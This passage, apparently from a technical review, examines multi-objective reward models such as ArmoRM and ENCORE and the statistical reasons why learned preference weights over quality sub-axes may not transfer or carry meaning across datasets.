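| ArmoRM with fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| ArmoRM with the gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

Splitting the score into 19 parts and using one fixed set of weights for every prompt added 1.3 points. Letting the weights vary by prompt added another 4.1, mostly on Chat Hard and Reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompt-dependent weights help most in difficult and nuanced cases.

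The ablation supports using varying weights to predict choices, but some of the gain may come from the gate's extra flexibility. A gate of this size has about 6 million adjustable parameters, compared with 19 for fixed weights. The table also has no equal-weight baseline, so it doesn't show how much the learned weights improved on averaging the sub-axes.

These scores are no longer the best. When they announced the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported that it ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard, but their paper already listed an Nvidia model slightly ahead, at 89.3. A later model, Decision-Tree-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 95.4%, according to SourcePulse's *RLHF-Reward-Modeling by RLHFlow*, a third-party summary of the code collection that contains ArmoRM. Some later comparisons leave out the Prior Sets category, which puts ArmoRM at about 90, still well below 95.4.

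### What ties the weights to particular datasets

"Helpfulness" appears twice among ArmoRM's 19 sub-axes. Wang and colleagues considered merging similar sub-axes but did not, because different judges had rated them by different criteria. They kept HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness separate for the same reason. About 200 annotators in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Keeping the sub-axes separate was sensible for prediction, but it means that each weight in ArmoRM applies to a quality as one dataset's raters saw it. Weight could shift from HelpSteer's helpfulness score to UltraFeedback's because GPT-4's ratings predict the labels better on some kinds of prompt, with no change in how much anyone values helpfulness.

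The gate may also have learned to recognise where a prompt came from, although this is an inference from the design and no experiment has shown it. Prompts from a Reddit forum, a coding collection and a set of mathematics problems look very different, and each source had its own judges. In UltraFeedback, the preference labels are a function of the sub-axis ratings. A gate that told the sources apart would better predict the training data by using whichever weights suit each source's labels. This would look like sensitivity to context, because weights that change on coding prompts could mean that people judge code differently, or that the people and models who labelled the coding data had different habits.

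Choice noise may affect the relative weights too. ArmoRM's weights can't all shrink together for a noisy dataset, because they must add up to 1 and all ten datasets share one $\beta$. The gate could still make less confident predictions for a noisy dataset by moving weight to sub-axes on which responses differ less. Two groups of judges who apply the same rule with different amounts of noise might then appear to care about different things.

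A leave-one-dataset-out test would address these possibilities by training the gate on nine of the ten datasets, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this for each dataset. Wang and colleagues report no such test in either version of their paper, and the main experiments in three later papers that examine ArmoRM or its method (*ENCORE*, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* and *reward-lens*) do not include one. Once the network's outputs were saved, Wang and colleagues trained the gate in under ten minutes on one graphics card, so all ten runs would take less than two hours.

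### Synonyms for "beautiful"

The model's download page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, includes a demonstration of how to read its weights. Wang and colleagues take a prompt from HelpSteer's validation set that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The response is a bare list of nine words, one of them a repeat. The code prints the three coefficients that are largest in absolute size:

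| Sub-axis | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| HelpSteer verbosity | −0.109 |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 0.079 |

The gate assigns about a fifth of its total weight to code complexity, even though the question has nothing to do with code. With equal weights, each of the 19 objectives would get 1/19, or about 0.05.

The scores themselves look reasonable. HelpSteer's annotators gave this response 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. ArmoRM predicts about 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. All five predictions are lower than the annotators' scores, but they put the attributes in nearly the right order.

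The strange weight may have a harmless explanation. The code-complexity score is a linear function of the same features as every other score, and outside code it may track something useful, such as how elaborate an answer is. It may also overlap so much with other scores that the gate could have put the weight on one of them with little effect on its predictions. In both cases, the predictions could be good even though the score's name is misleading, and a person who read the weight as a preference would wrongly conclude that people who want synonyms care most about code complexity.

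The coefficient's size is also hard to interpret without the scores, since two lists of synonyms might hardly differ on code complexity. But even a small coefficient can matter a great deal once it is multiplied by $\beta$. One extra point of verbosity on HelpSteer's scale raises ArmoRM's verbosity score by 0.2, which lowers the final score by about 0.022. If $\beta$ were still at its starting value of 100, this would reduce a response's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to about 10%.

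This prompt shows that a clearly labeled weight may have no clear meaning, even in an example that the model's developers chose to publish. One prompt isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Fixed weights and entropy weights

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 reward models use the same kind of human ratings as HelpSteer but keep the attribute weights fixed across prompts. Wang and colleagues report RewardBench scores of 89.3 for the version with 340 billion parameters and 86.3 for the version with 70 billion. A large enough model can evidently match ArmoRM without a gate.

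The method of choosing these fixed weights matters more for a transfer test. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *ENCORE* that the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 teams used grid search on the benchmark dataset, trying many combinations and keeping the one that scored best. They warn that this risks data leakage. If their account is right, the weights describe how RewardBench's labels relate to the ratings, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to HelpSteer2's annotators. A high score on that benchmark would also not be an independent test of the weights, although the score is probably inflated only slightly because there are so few weights to tune.

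Li and colleagues also state that learned weights often generalise poorly and need recalibrating for each new dataset. They make this claim in their introduction without citing a test of it. Their alternative, ENCORE, doesn't learn weights from choices at all. It scores responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and gives less weight to rules whose ratings are more spread out. The measure of spread is entropy, $H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$, where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that get rating $z$ on rule $k$. The weights are

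$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ set to 2 by default. For example, a rule whose ratings fall equally often on each of five values has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives one value 90% of the time and a second value 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33, and its weight is about 1.9 times as large.

The idea came from a pattern in two datasets, HH-RLHF and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. A large language model rated the responses on each rule, and Li and colleagues checked how often the response that humans preferred had the higher rating. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Both correlations are strong, but each is based on only ten rules.

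The theoretical argument is weaker than the pattern. Li and colleagues prove that training would leave a "maximally entropic" rule with a weight near zero, but they take this to mean a rule that doesn't rate the better response higher. A rule could use all five ratings equally often, giving it maximum entropy, and still rate the preferred response higher every time. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and so receive the largest weight, although it could never affect a comparison.

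On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5. With the same scorer, an ArmoRM-style gate scored 86.0 and equal weights scored 85.5, so the gate added only half a point here. When learned weights add so little, an accuracy-based transfer test can hardly detect whether they suit a new dataset, because even the wrong weights would predict about as well as before.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different underlying network, the same Bradley-Terry model that ArmoRM started from. The weights did not change, because they come from the ratings in the training data. ENCORE again beat equal weights, by 83.1 to 77.7. Most of the improvement came from prompts that a model should answer, where accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, whereas with the first network it had come mostly from prompts that a model should not answer. Random weights did worse than equal weights with the first network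 and better with the second. How well a set of weights predicts therefore depends heavily on the scorer, even when the sub-axes have the same names.

ENCORE's weights might transfer well without revealing anything about preferences. The formula uses only the distribution of a language model's ratings, with no data on human choices. Getting the same weights on two datasets would show that the ratings had similar spreads in both.

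### Training the scores and the preferences together

ArmoRM's scorer is fixed before the gate learns any weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train the sub-axis scores and an overall preference score at the same time. Two linear layers, or heads, share one network. The first head, $u$, outputs a single preference score, and the second, $W$, outputs the sub-axis scores. The training objective adds the two penalties together:

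$$\min_{h, u, W}\; -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\!\left(u^\top \left[h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\right]\right) + \sum_{\text{ratings}} \lVert W^\top h(x, y) - s \rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_c$ is the chosen response, and $y_r$ is the rejected one. In practice, each sum is an average over its dataset. The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets, which is useful because ratings on several sub-axes are scarce.

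Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the language model Mistral 7B on the HelpSteer2 ratings alone and another jointly on those ratings and 40,000 preference pairs. When they scored responses by the plain average of the sub-axis scores, joint training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0 to 79.9. In a separate comparison, they added a gate like ArmoRM's to a jointly trained model with 8 billion parameters. This model matched ArmoRM's RewardBench average of 90.4, excluding the Prior Sets category, with about one-sixteenth as many training examples.

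The weights in the Mistral comparison were equal before and after, so the 14-point gain came entirely from changes in the scores. Zhang and colleagues explain that preference training corrects the position of responses in the shared network's representation. They also prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average across a response's sub-axes, under assumptions including that ratings and preferences are positively related overall.

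This clearly improves prediction but makes the weights harder to interpret, because a "correctness" score from such a model may partly reflect which responses people preferred for other reasons. If judges in the preference data liked confident answers, confidence could raise the correctness score, and a weight on correctness would then partly measure a preference for confidence. If the same scorer were used to fit weights on a second dataset, its scores would still reflect the first dataset's preferences. ArmoRM has a milder form of this problem. Wang and colleagues froze the network before fitting the 19 scores, but it had already learned from preference data as a Bradley-Terry model.

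### Measurements inside ArmoRM

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for examining how reward models arrive at their scores. Nadaf tested it on ArmoRM and on Skywork, a reward model with a single output, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. Both models have 32 layers, and Nadaf measured how far through them the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size. In Skywork, this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of pair. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier and varied more, from 64% on average for correctness pairs to 78% for safety pairs. Nadaf takes this as a sign of ArmoRM's several objectives.

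Nadaf's main finding is that the size of a component's contribution to a reward model's score does not reliably indicate its causal effect on that score. The score can be split exactly into the contributions of the model's internal components. Nadaf compared the size of each contribution with the effect measured by patching, which replaces a component's activity on one response in a pair with its activity on the other and records how much the score changes. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.03 in ArmoRM, or essentially none, and −0.26 in Skywork. Each test used one pair of responses per category, so the exact values are uncertain, but none of the six correlations was strongly positive.

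These components are parts of the network, not sub-axes, so the result doesn't directly show that ArmoRM's weights are misleading. The final score is a weighted sum of the sub-axis scores, and raising one score by 0.1 would change the total by 0.1 times its coefficient. But all 19 scores come from the same features, so an edit to a response will usually change several at once. Nadaf found this kind of overlap when comparing ArmoRM's internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.34 to 0.95.

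Nadaf's software also simplifies the gate, the part of ArmoRM that matters most for a transfer test. The gate changes the weights with every prompt, so ArmoRM has no single direction that corresponds to a higher score. By default, the software uses the unweighted average of the 19 sub-axis directions. Measurements along that direction can show how ArmoRM forms its scores, but not how the gate's weights differ between prompts from Reddit, HelpSteer and the other sources.

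## Comparing weights learned on different datasets

Go and colleagues learned two sets of 14 weights over the same qualities, one from HH-RLHF and one from SHP. Fitted weights can change while the judging rule stays the same, and two very different sets of weights can predict nearly the same winners, so a difference between the two sets doesn't necessarily mean the judges wanted different things.

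### Choice noise

Suppose a judge gives each response a total, using a fixed importance $\beta_j$ for each sub-axis, and picks the response with the higher total, except that a random error blurs the comparison. If the error follows a logistic distribution with scale $\sigma$, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j (\beta_j/\sigma)\left(s_j(A) - s_j(B)\right)}}$$

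A regression on the choices therefore estimates $\beta_j/\sigma$. It can't recover $\beta_j$ itself, because doubling every $\beta_j$ and doubling $\sigma$ produces the same choices.

Suppose two groups of annotators apply the same rule, which weights the sub-axes correctness, clarity and length by (2, 1, −0.5). Careful annotators with $\sigma = 1$ yield learned weights of (2, 1, −0.5), while hurried annotators with $\sigma = 2$ yield (1, 0.5, −0.25). If response A is one point more correct than B and otherwise equal, 88% of the careful annotators choose it but only 73% of the hurried ones. In both groups, a point of correctness is worth two points of clarity. We can't tell from the choices whether the second group was hurried or just cared half as much about everything, so a claim about shared preferences has to rest on the ratios.

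People who study consumer choice have long argued about this. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that much of the apparent variation in consumers' weights is in scale, with all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. On 10 datasets, it compares a model that lets only the noise vary between people, one that lets the weights vary, and one that lets both vary.

Noise also includes whatever the model leaves out. If judges enjoy humour but nobody scored it, and it is unrelated to the scored sub-axes, its influence ends up in the error term and shrinks all the weights. Adding a humour score to only one dataset would then make that dataset's weights larger.

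### Units and spread

Suppose one extra point of correctness adds 0.8 to a response's total in both datasets. Researchers usually standardise the scores before fitting the weights, so each weight measures the effect of one standard deviation. If correctness scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 in the first dataset and 0.5 in the second, the standardised weights are 1.2 (0.8 × 1.5) and 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). Correctness then seems to matter three times as much in the first dataset, although the judges are identical.

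Differences in spread can even reverse the order of two weights. Suppose clarity is also worth 0.8 per point, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first dataset and 1.5 in the second. The standardised weights for correctness and clarity are then 1.2 and 0.4 in the first dataset, and 0.4 and 1.2 in the second.

Weights from two datasets can be compared by dividing each standardised weight by the standard deviation of that quality's scores, which gives an effect per point, or by standardising each quality with the same mean and standard deviation in both datasets. Weights standardised within each dataset correctly describe how much a quality moved the choices in that dataset, but that depends on the responses as well as the judges. Because Go and colleagues standardised on their training data, some of the difference between their two sets may come from the responses.

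Effects per point are comparable across datasets only if the scorer uses its scale the same way on each dataset. A language model might give most chat responses a 7 or 8 but spread Reddit comments from 2 to 9, either because the comments vary more in quality or because it grades the two kinds of text differently.

### Sub-axes that the model leaves out

A missing quality does more damage when it is related to one of the scored sub-axes. Take again the judges who care only about detail, with a researcher who scored only length. In a linear regression, the fitted weight on length is

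$$\hat{w}_{\text{length}} = w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{detail}} \times \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which detail rises for each unit of length. Let the true weights be 0 for length and 1 for detail. In a dataset where longer responses are more informative, with $\delta = 0.6$, the length weight comes out at 0.6. In a dataset where the long responses are mostly padding and the short ones are dense, with $\delta = -0.3$, it comes out at −0.3. The sign has flipped, although the judges never looked at length in either dataset. Logistic regression doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the same thing happens there.

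Adding a detail score would fix this example, but nobody can be sure that a list of sub-axes is complete, and the members of a longer list tend to overlap more. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) encountered this overlap in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, where they asked language models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented city names. For each feature, they calculated how often the item with more of it won, then fitted a logistic regression on all the features together. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, names more common among babies born in 2020 won 72% of their comparisons, and names more common among babies born in 2000 won 69%. Many names are popular in both years, so the regression has to split the weight between the two features. Blumer and colleagues warn that a coefficient can be closer to zero than the win rate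 suggests because the regression moves weight to a correlated feature that predicts better. The split could be quite different in two datasets with slightly different mixtures of names.

### Judging rules that are not weighted sums

Some judges may not add qualities up. Suppose a judge's overall rating of a response is the minimum of its correctness and clarity scores. This judge would find a clear explanation useless if it was wrong, and a correct one useless if nobody could follow it.

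In a dataset of hard technical questions, correctness scores might run from 2 to 5 and clarity scores from 6 to 9. The minimum is then always the correctness score, so the fitted weights on correctness and clarity are (1, 0), apart from choice noise. In a dataset of easy questions with messy answers, correctness might run from 8 to 10 and clarity from 3 to 6, which makes clarity the minimum and the weights (0, 1). If the two qualities are unrelated in the second dataset, weights from the first will predict its choices no better than chance. If a researcher instead compares two datasets of hard technical questions, the weights will match, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that these judges never care about clarity.

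*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that weights can misstate importance even in very simple conditions. It studies evaluators, such as hotel guests and peer reviewers, who score something on several criteria and also give an overall score. It assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Its theorem on importance covers two yes-or-no criteria, with no noise and with weights fitted by ordinary least squares. Even then, the less important criterion can get the larger weight, and two equally important criteria can get unequal weights. Both errors occur because some combinations of scores are more common in the sample than others.

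Kitch and Shah illustrate this with a rule that gives an overall score of 1 if both criteria are met and 0 otherwise. Let $n_{\text{both}}$ be the number of responses that are correct and clear, $n_1$ the number that are only correct, and $n_2$ the number that are only clear. Least squares chooses $a_1$ and $a_2$ to minimise

$$n_{\text{both}}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2 + n_1 a_1^2 + n_2 a_2^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $n_1 a_1 = n_2 a_2$, so $a_1/a_2 = n_2/n_1$. The ratio of the weights depends only on the sample. The table shows this with invented counts and also includes a judge to whom correctness really matters more.

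| Judge's rule | Both | Only correct | Only clear | Weight on correctness | Weight on clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both, otherwise 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 1 if both, otherwise 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 1 if both, 0.2 if only correct, otherwise 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

In the second and third rows, the many responses that are correct but unclear get low overall scores, which lowers the weight on correctness. The judge in the third row gives some credit for correctness alone and none for clarity alone, yet clarity gets the larger weight.

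This matters for comparisons between annotator groups. Kitch and Shah discuss an earlier study of how evaluators weigh feasibility and novelty, which found that evaluators with expertise in only one of two relevant fields gave more weight to novelty than those with expertise in both. Under the theorem, the evaluators with expertise in both fields could be the ones who truly give novelty more weight. Kitch and Shah have not shown that this is the case, but a researcher could check by looking at how often each combination of scores occurred in each group.

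More flexible models don't remove the problem entirely. Kitch and Shah consider models that transform each criterion, transform the total and include every interaction between criteria. For some judging rules, even the best such model has an error within a constant factor of random guessing. Without the interactions, the model puts a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order for some rules. These worst-case results prove that such rules exist, but not how often judges use them. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should get a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear adjustments.

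They also simulated the minimum rule, with two criteria scored from 1 to 5. The error of linear regression stopped falling at around 400 examples. Their method, which starts from a linear model and adjusts it where the data don't fit, kept improving. At 1,000 examples, the linear model's average error was more than 13 times as large as their method's. On real hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the method cut the avoidable part of the error by up to 69%, but this was small compared with the noise in the ratings. A linear model therefore predicts hotel ratings almost as well as a better model does, even though its weights may misdescribe how guests judge hotels.

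Kitch and Shah's theorems concern overall scores, whereas most preference datasets record choices between pairs. The effect of uneven samples very likely carries over to pairwise choices, since logistic regression also fits whatever combinations the data contain. Kitch and Shah also assume that more of a feature is never worse, which is reasonable for correctness but not for length.

### Testing whether more than the noise has changed

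Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test in 1993 for separating a change in noise from a change in relative weights. With $K$ sub-axes and two datasets, it goes as follows:

1. Fit the weights separately on each dataset and record the log-likelihoods, $L_1$ and $L_2$. The log-likelihood measures how probable the fitted model makes the recorded choices.
2. Fit both datasets together with a single set of weights, but multiply all the weights by a free positive number $\lambda$ in the second dataset. Here $\lambda$ is the noise of the first dataset divided by the noise of the second. Record the log-likelihood $L_\lambda$.
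3. Calculate $-2\left[L_\lambda - (L_1 + L_2)\right]$ and compare it with a chi-squared distribution. A large value means that the two datasets need different relative weights.
4. If the value is not large, fit both datasets again with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, record $L_{\text{pooled}}$, and use $-2\left[L_{\text{pooled}} - L_\lambda\right]$ to test whether the noise differs.

The test in step 3 has $2K - (K + 1) = K - 1$ degrees of freedom, because the separate fits have $2K$ parameters and the joint fit has $K$ weights plus $\lambda$. This equals the number of independent ratios among $K$ weights. With a single sub-axis, there are no ratios to test. Step 4 fixes one parameter, so it has one degree of freedom.

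In an invented example with three sub-axes, suppose $L_1$ is −3,100, $L_2$ is −3,300 and $L_\lambda$ is −6,401.5. The first statistic is 3.0, below the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so one set of relative weights fits both datasets acceptably. If $L_{\text{pooled}}$ is −6,420, the second statistic is 37, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so the noise differs between the datasets.

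The test in step 3 can reject equal weights even when the judges follow the same rule, if scores were standardised within each dataset, a sub-axis is missing or the judges use a minimum rule. With tens of thousands of pairs, it will also detect differences too small to matter, so the size of the change needs reporting alongside the result. The fits must not use the regularisation that Go and colleagues used, because a penalised fit doesn't maximise the likelihood. If each annotator labelled many pairs, the choices aren't independent, and the test rejects too often at the usual thresholds.

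Passing the test also has limits as evidence. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models for two groups that have the same preferences and differ only in noise. They repeat a warning that in more general models, where both preferences and noise vary from person to person, it may be impossible to tell a difference in noise from a difference in preferences.

### Why predictions can survive a change of weights

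Suppose the score differences on two sub-axes follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. One model uses only the first sub-axis, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). The models have nothing in common as descriptions of a judge, yet they pick the same winner in about 86% of pairs. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' score differences, the share of pairs on which they agree is

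$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the arccosine is 0.451 and the agreement is 0.856. Equal weights give even higher agreement, because they lie between the two extremes.

| Correlation between the sub-axes | Agreement of (1, 0) with (0, 1) | Agreement of (1, 0) with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 93% |

If two models agree on 86% of pairs, their accuracy can't differ by more than about 14 percentage points, whatever the judges choose. The gap will usually be smaller, because the models disagree mostly on close pairs, where the judges' choices are noisy. A transfer test based on accuracy therefore has little power when good qualities go together, as they often do in responses from language models of very different ability. It has more power on pairs where one response is more correct and the other is clearer.

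Psychologists noticed long ago that exact weights matter little for prediction. Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights can often replace regression weights with little loss of accuracy, provided that every predictor points in the right direction. For example, suppose the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, and their best weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If each predictor instead gets a weight of 0.5, the expected loss in explained variance per predictor is the variance of the best weights around 0.5, which is 1/48, or about 2 percentage points. With three predictors, the best weights would explain about 81% of the variance on average and equal weights about 75%.

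In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed practical prediction problems, including how well graduate students would do. Equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. One reason is that regression weights from a small sample contain sampling error, which equal weights don't. This matters less for preference datasets with tens of thousands of pairs. The other main reason, correlation between the predictors, applies fully to preference data.

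A recent result on preference data agrees with Dawes. For *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions. They chose the better version overall, then compared the two on speaker likeness, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. Huo and colleagues turned the votes on each of these five dimensions into a score, added the scores with equal weights, and used the total to predict the majority's overall choice. On 302 comparisons, this method was right for 93.0% of held-out pairs. A more flexible model, with separate weights for each dimension and extra terms for ties, was right 92.1% of the time.

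The same listeners made the overall choice and then scored the individual dimensions. Some may have marked up their favourite's scores, which would make any positive weights predict well. Huo and colleagues say their result does not establish that the five dimensions are complete or that the equal-weight sum of their scores causes the overall preference.

On 293 comparisons of Spanish recordings, the equal-weight sum was right 82.6% of the time, about 10 points lower than in Japanese. The weights were equal by design in both languages, so a change in fitted weights can't explain the drop. All three listeners gave the same overall verdict in 48% of the Spanish comparisons, compared with 60% of the Japanese ones. A fall in accuracy after transfer may therefore reflect noisier labels, which is why transferred weights need comparing with weights fitted on the new dataset.

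Prediction accuracy can also depend little on *which* criteria a model uses. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted real verdicts, such as upvotes on short stories and accepted answers on a mathematics site, from large banks of criteria scored by language models and programs. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one, where 0.5 is chance. For story upvotes, the AUC was 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144.

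Spangher and colleagues then deliberately removed criteria, keeping random sets of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They refitted the model on each set and compared it with a large model trained on the full text. They measured how far the AUC fell short of the large model's, and also "regret", meaning how much less often the criteria model's top pick from a group of texts was one that people had chosen than the large model's was. Across eight tasks, the median rank correlation between the shortfall and the regret was 0.65, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.77. They also report that regret changed with AUC in the same way whether they removed the most predictive criteria, the least predictive or a random selection.

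This experiment refitted the model after every removal, so it isn't a transfer test. But it suggests that criteria can substitute for one another when picking winners. Two models with the same accuracy may rely on different criteria, so accuracy alone won't show which criteria the judges used.

Good linear prediction also doesn't show that judges add up qualities. Spangher and colleagues tried to improve on a linear model of their criteria with curves, interactions and several kinds of decision tree. On one set of mathematics answers, AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.720, and on stories the linear model did best, at 0.658. Judges who follow the minimum rule, which is non-linear, could still produce results like these. If correctness is always the scarcer quality, a linear model with weights (1, 0) fits their judgments perfectly, and no interaction term could improve it.

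### Measures of agreement

No single number captures everything that can happen to a set of weights. Three measures compare the weights directly.

The cosine similarity between weights $w$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

The cosine between two sets of weights is 1 when one set is a positive multiple of the other and −1 when they are exact opposites. It doesn't depend on the weights' overall size, so choice noise doesn't affect it, but the units of each sub-axis do. For example, the standardised weights (1.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.2) have a cosine of only 0.6, even though they came from a single judging rule.

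Rank correlation compares the order of the weights from largest to smallest, again on a scale from −1 to 1. Sign agreement is the share of sub-axes whose weights have the same sign in both datasets. The next table compares one set of weights, (2, 1, −0.5), with three possible sets from a second dataset. The last column uses the agreement formula and assumes the sub-axes are uncorrelated and have equal spread.

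| Second set of weights | What changed | Cosine | Rank correlation | Sign agreement | Same predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, −0.25) | More choice noise | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| (1, 2, −0.5) | Correctness and clarity swapped | 0.81 | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| (2, 1, 0.5) | Length flipped sign | 0.90 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 | 86% |

Flipping the sign of a small weight barely changes the cosine similarity and leaves the rank correlation at its maximum. Sign agreement detects the flip but not the swap between the correctness and clarity weights.

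High values can also arise by chance. If every sub-axis runs from bad to good, most weights will be positive in any dataset, and signs will agree even if the judges have little in common. Two unrelated sets of weights, drawn at random between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75 when there are many sub-axes. With only three sub-axes, the ranking of sub-axes by weight will be the same in two unrelated sets one time in six.

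Sampling error, by contrast, makes weights look less stable than they are. To see what chance alone would produce, Blumer and colleagues ranked the numbers and names in their experiment at random and calculated the same win rates. In one random order, palindromic numbers won only 32% of their comparisons. Only about 17% of the pairs involved this feature, so the results of a few pairs made a large difference by chance. A weight estimated from so little data could easily change sign in a second dataset, so a change of sign is weak evidence of instability unless both estimates are clearly different from zero.

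Two further measures compare predictions. Transferred accuracy is the share of pairs in the new dataset whose winner the old weights predict correctly. In-domain accuracy is the same share for weights fitted on the new dataset, measured on pairs held out of the fitting. The equal-weight baseline shows what one could have achieved without learning any weights. Retained gain combines all three:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{transferred accuracy} - \text{equal-weight accuracy}}{\text{in-domain accuracy} - \text{equal-weight accuracy}}$$

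Suppose that equal weights predict 70% of choices, weights fitted on the new dataset predict 74%, and transferred weights predict 73%. The transferred weights gain 3 points over equal weights and the fitted weights gain 4, so the retained gain is 3/4, or 75%. Comparing 73% directly with 74% would make the transfer look nearly perfect, because equal weights already account for 70 of those points. If the transferred weights had predicted 69%, the retained gain would be −25%, because they would be less accurate than equal weights.

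The measure becomes unstable when learning weights improves accuracy only slightly. If in-domain accuracy were 70.5%, a quarter-point change in transferred accuracy would move the retained gain by 50 percentage points. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, a quarter of a point is two or three pairs. In *SpeechCritic*, the flexible model did worse than equal weights, so the denominator would be negative and the ratio meaningless. In such cases the three accuracies are more informative than their ratio.

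The baseline also requires choosing a sign for each weight. Correctness counts as good, but length could count either way. If a researcher chooses the sign for length by looking at the new dataset, the baseline already uses information from that dataset.

All the accuracy measures are unaffected by choice noise, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes the predicted winner. Testing whether the predicted probabilities still hold requires a measure such as log loss, the average Bradley-Terry training penalty, which rises when the weights are too large for noisy judges.

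### Weights that cannot be negative

Many models force the weights to be zero or positive, as ArmoRM's gate does. This is sensible if everyone agrees that more of each quality is better, and it can prevent absurd results in small samples. But it hides sign flips between datasets. If a weight would have been −0.5 in one dataset and 0.3 in another, the constrained weights will be about 0 and 0.3, as if the quality only mattered more in one place than the other. If the weights would have been −0.5 and −0.1, both will become 0, and the weight will look perfectly stable. The other weights also shift to compensate for the constraint.

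Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, published their weights both with and without the restriction. To train a language model to write peer reviews of scientific papers, they needed a reward that reflected what people like in a review. They took votes between pairs of reviews, some by humans and some by AI systems, and scored every review on nine aspects. Eight aspects measure how much of the review is made up of a certain kind of sentence, such as criticism or praise. The ninth measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the manuscript's.

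An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gave five negative weights out of nine. Taechoyotin and Acuna considered this "not qualitatively sensible" and turned to a version that allows ties and requires positive weights. They also tried rescaling the original weights by subtracting the smallest weight from each, dividing by the range, and multiplying so that the weights sum to nine.

| Aspect | Unrestricted fit | The same fit, rescaled | Restricted fit with ties |
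|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | −0.20 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Examples | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance and relevance | −0.14 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Materials and methods | 0.22 | 1.16 | 0.00 |
| Praise | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Presentation and reporting | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Results and discussion | −0.05 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| Overlap with the manuscript | 1.21 | 2.35 | 19.09 |

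The rescaling turns a mild penalty for criticism into a reward. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number keeps reviews in the same order, but adding a constant can change the order. Subtracting −0.74 from every weight adds 0.74 times the sum of all nine scores to a review's total, so the new model favors reviews with higher scores overall. The F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.33 after the rescaling. The restricted fit did better, at 0.55, but it also handled ties differently, so the restriction may not explain the improvement.

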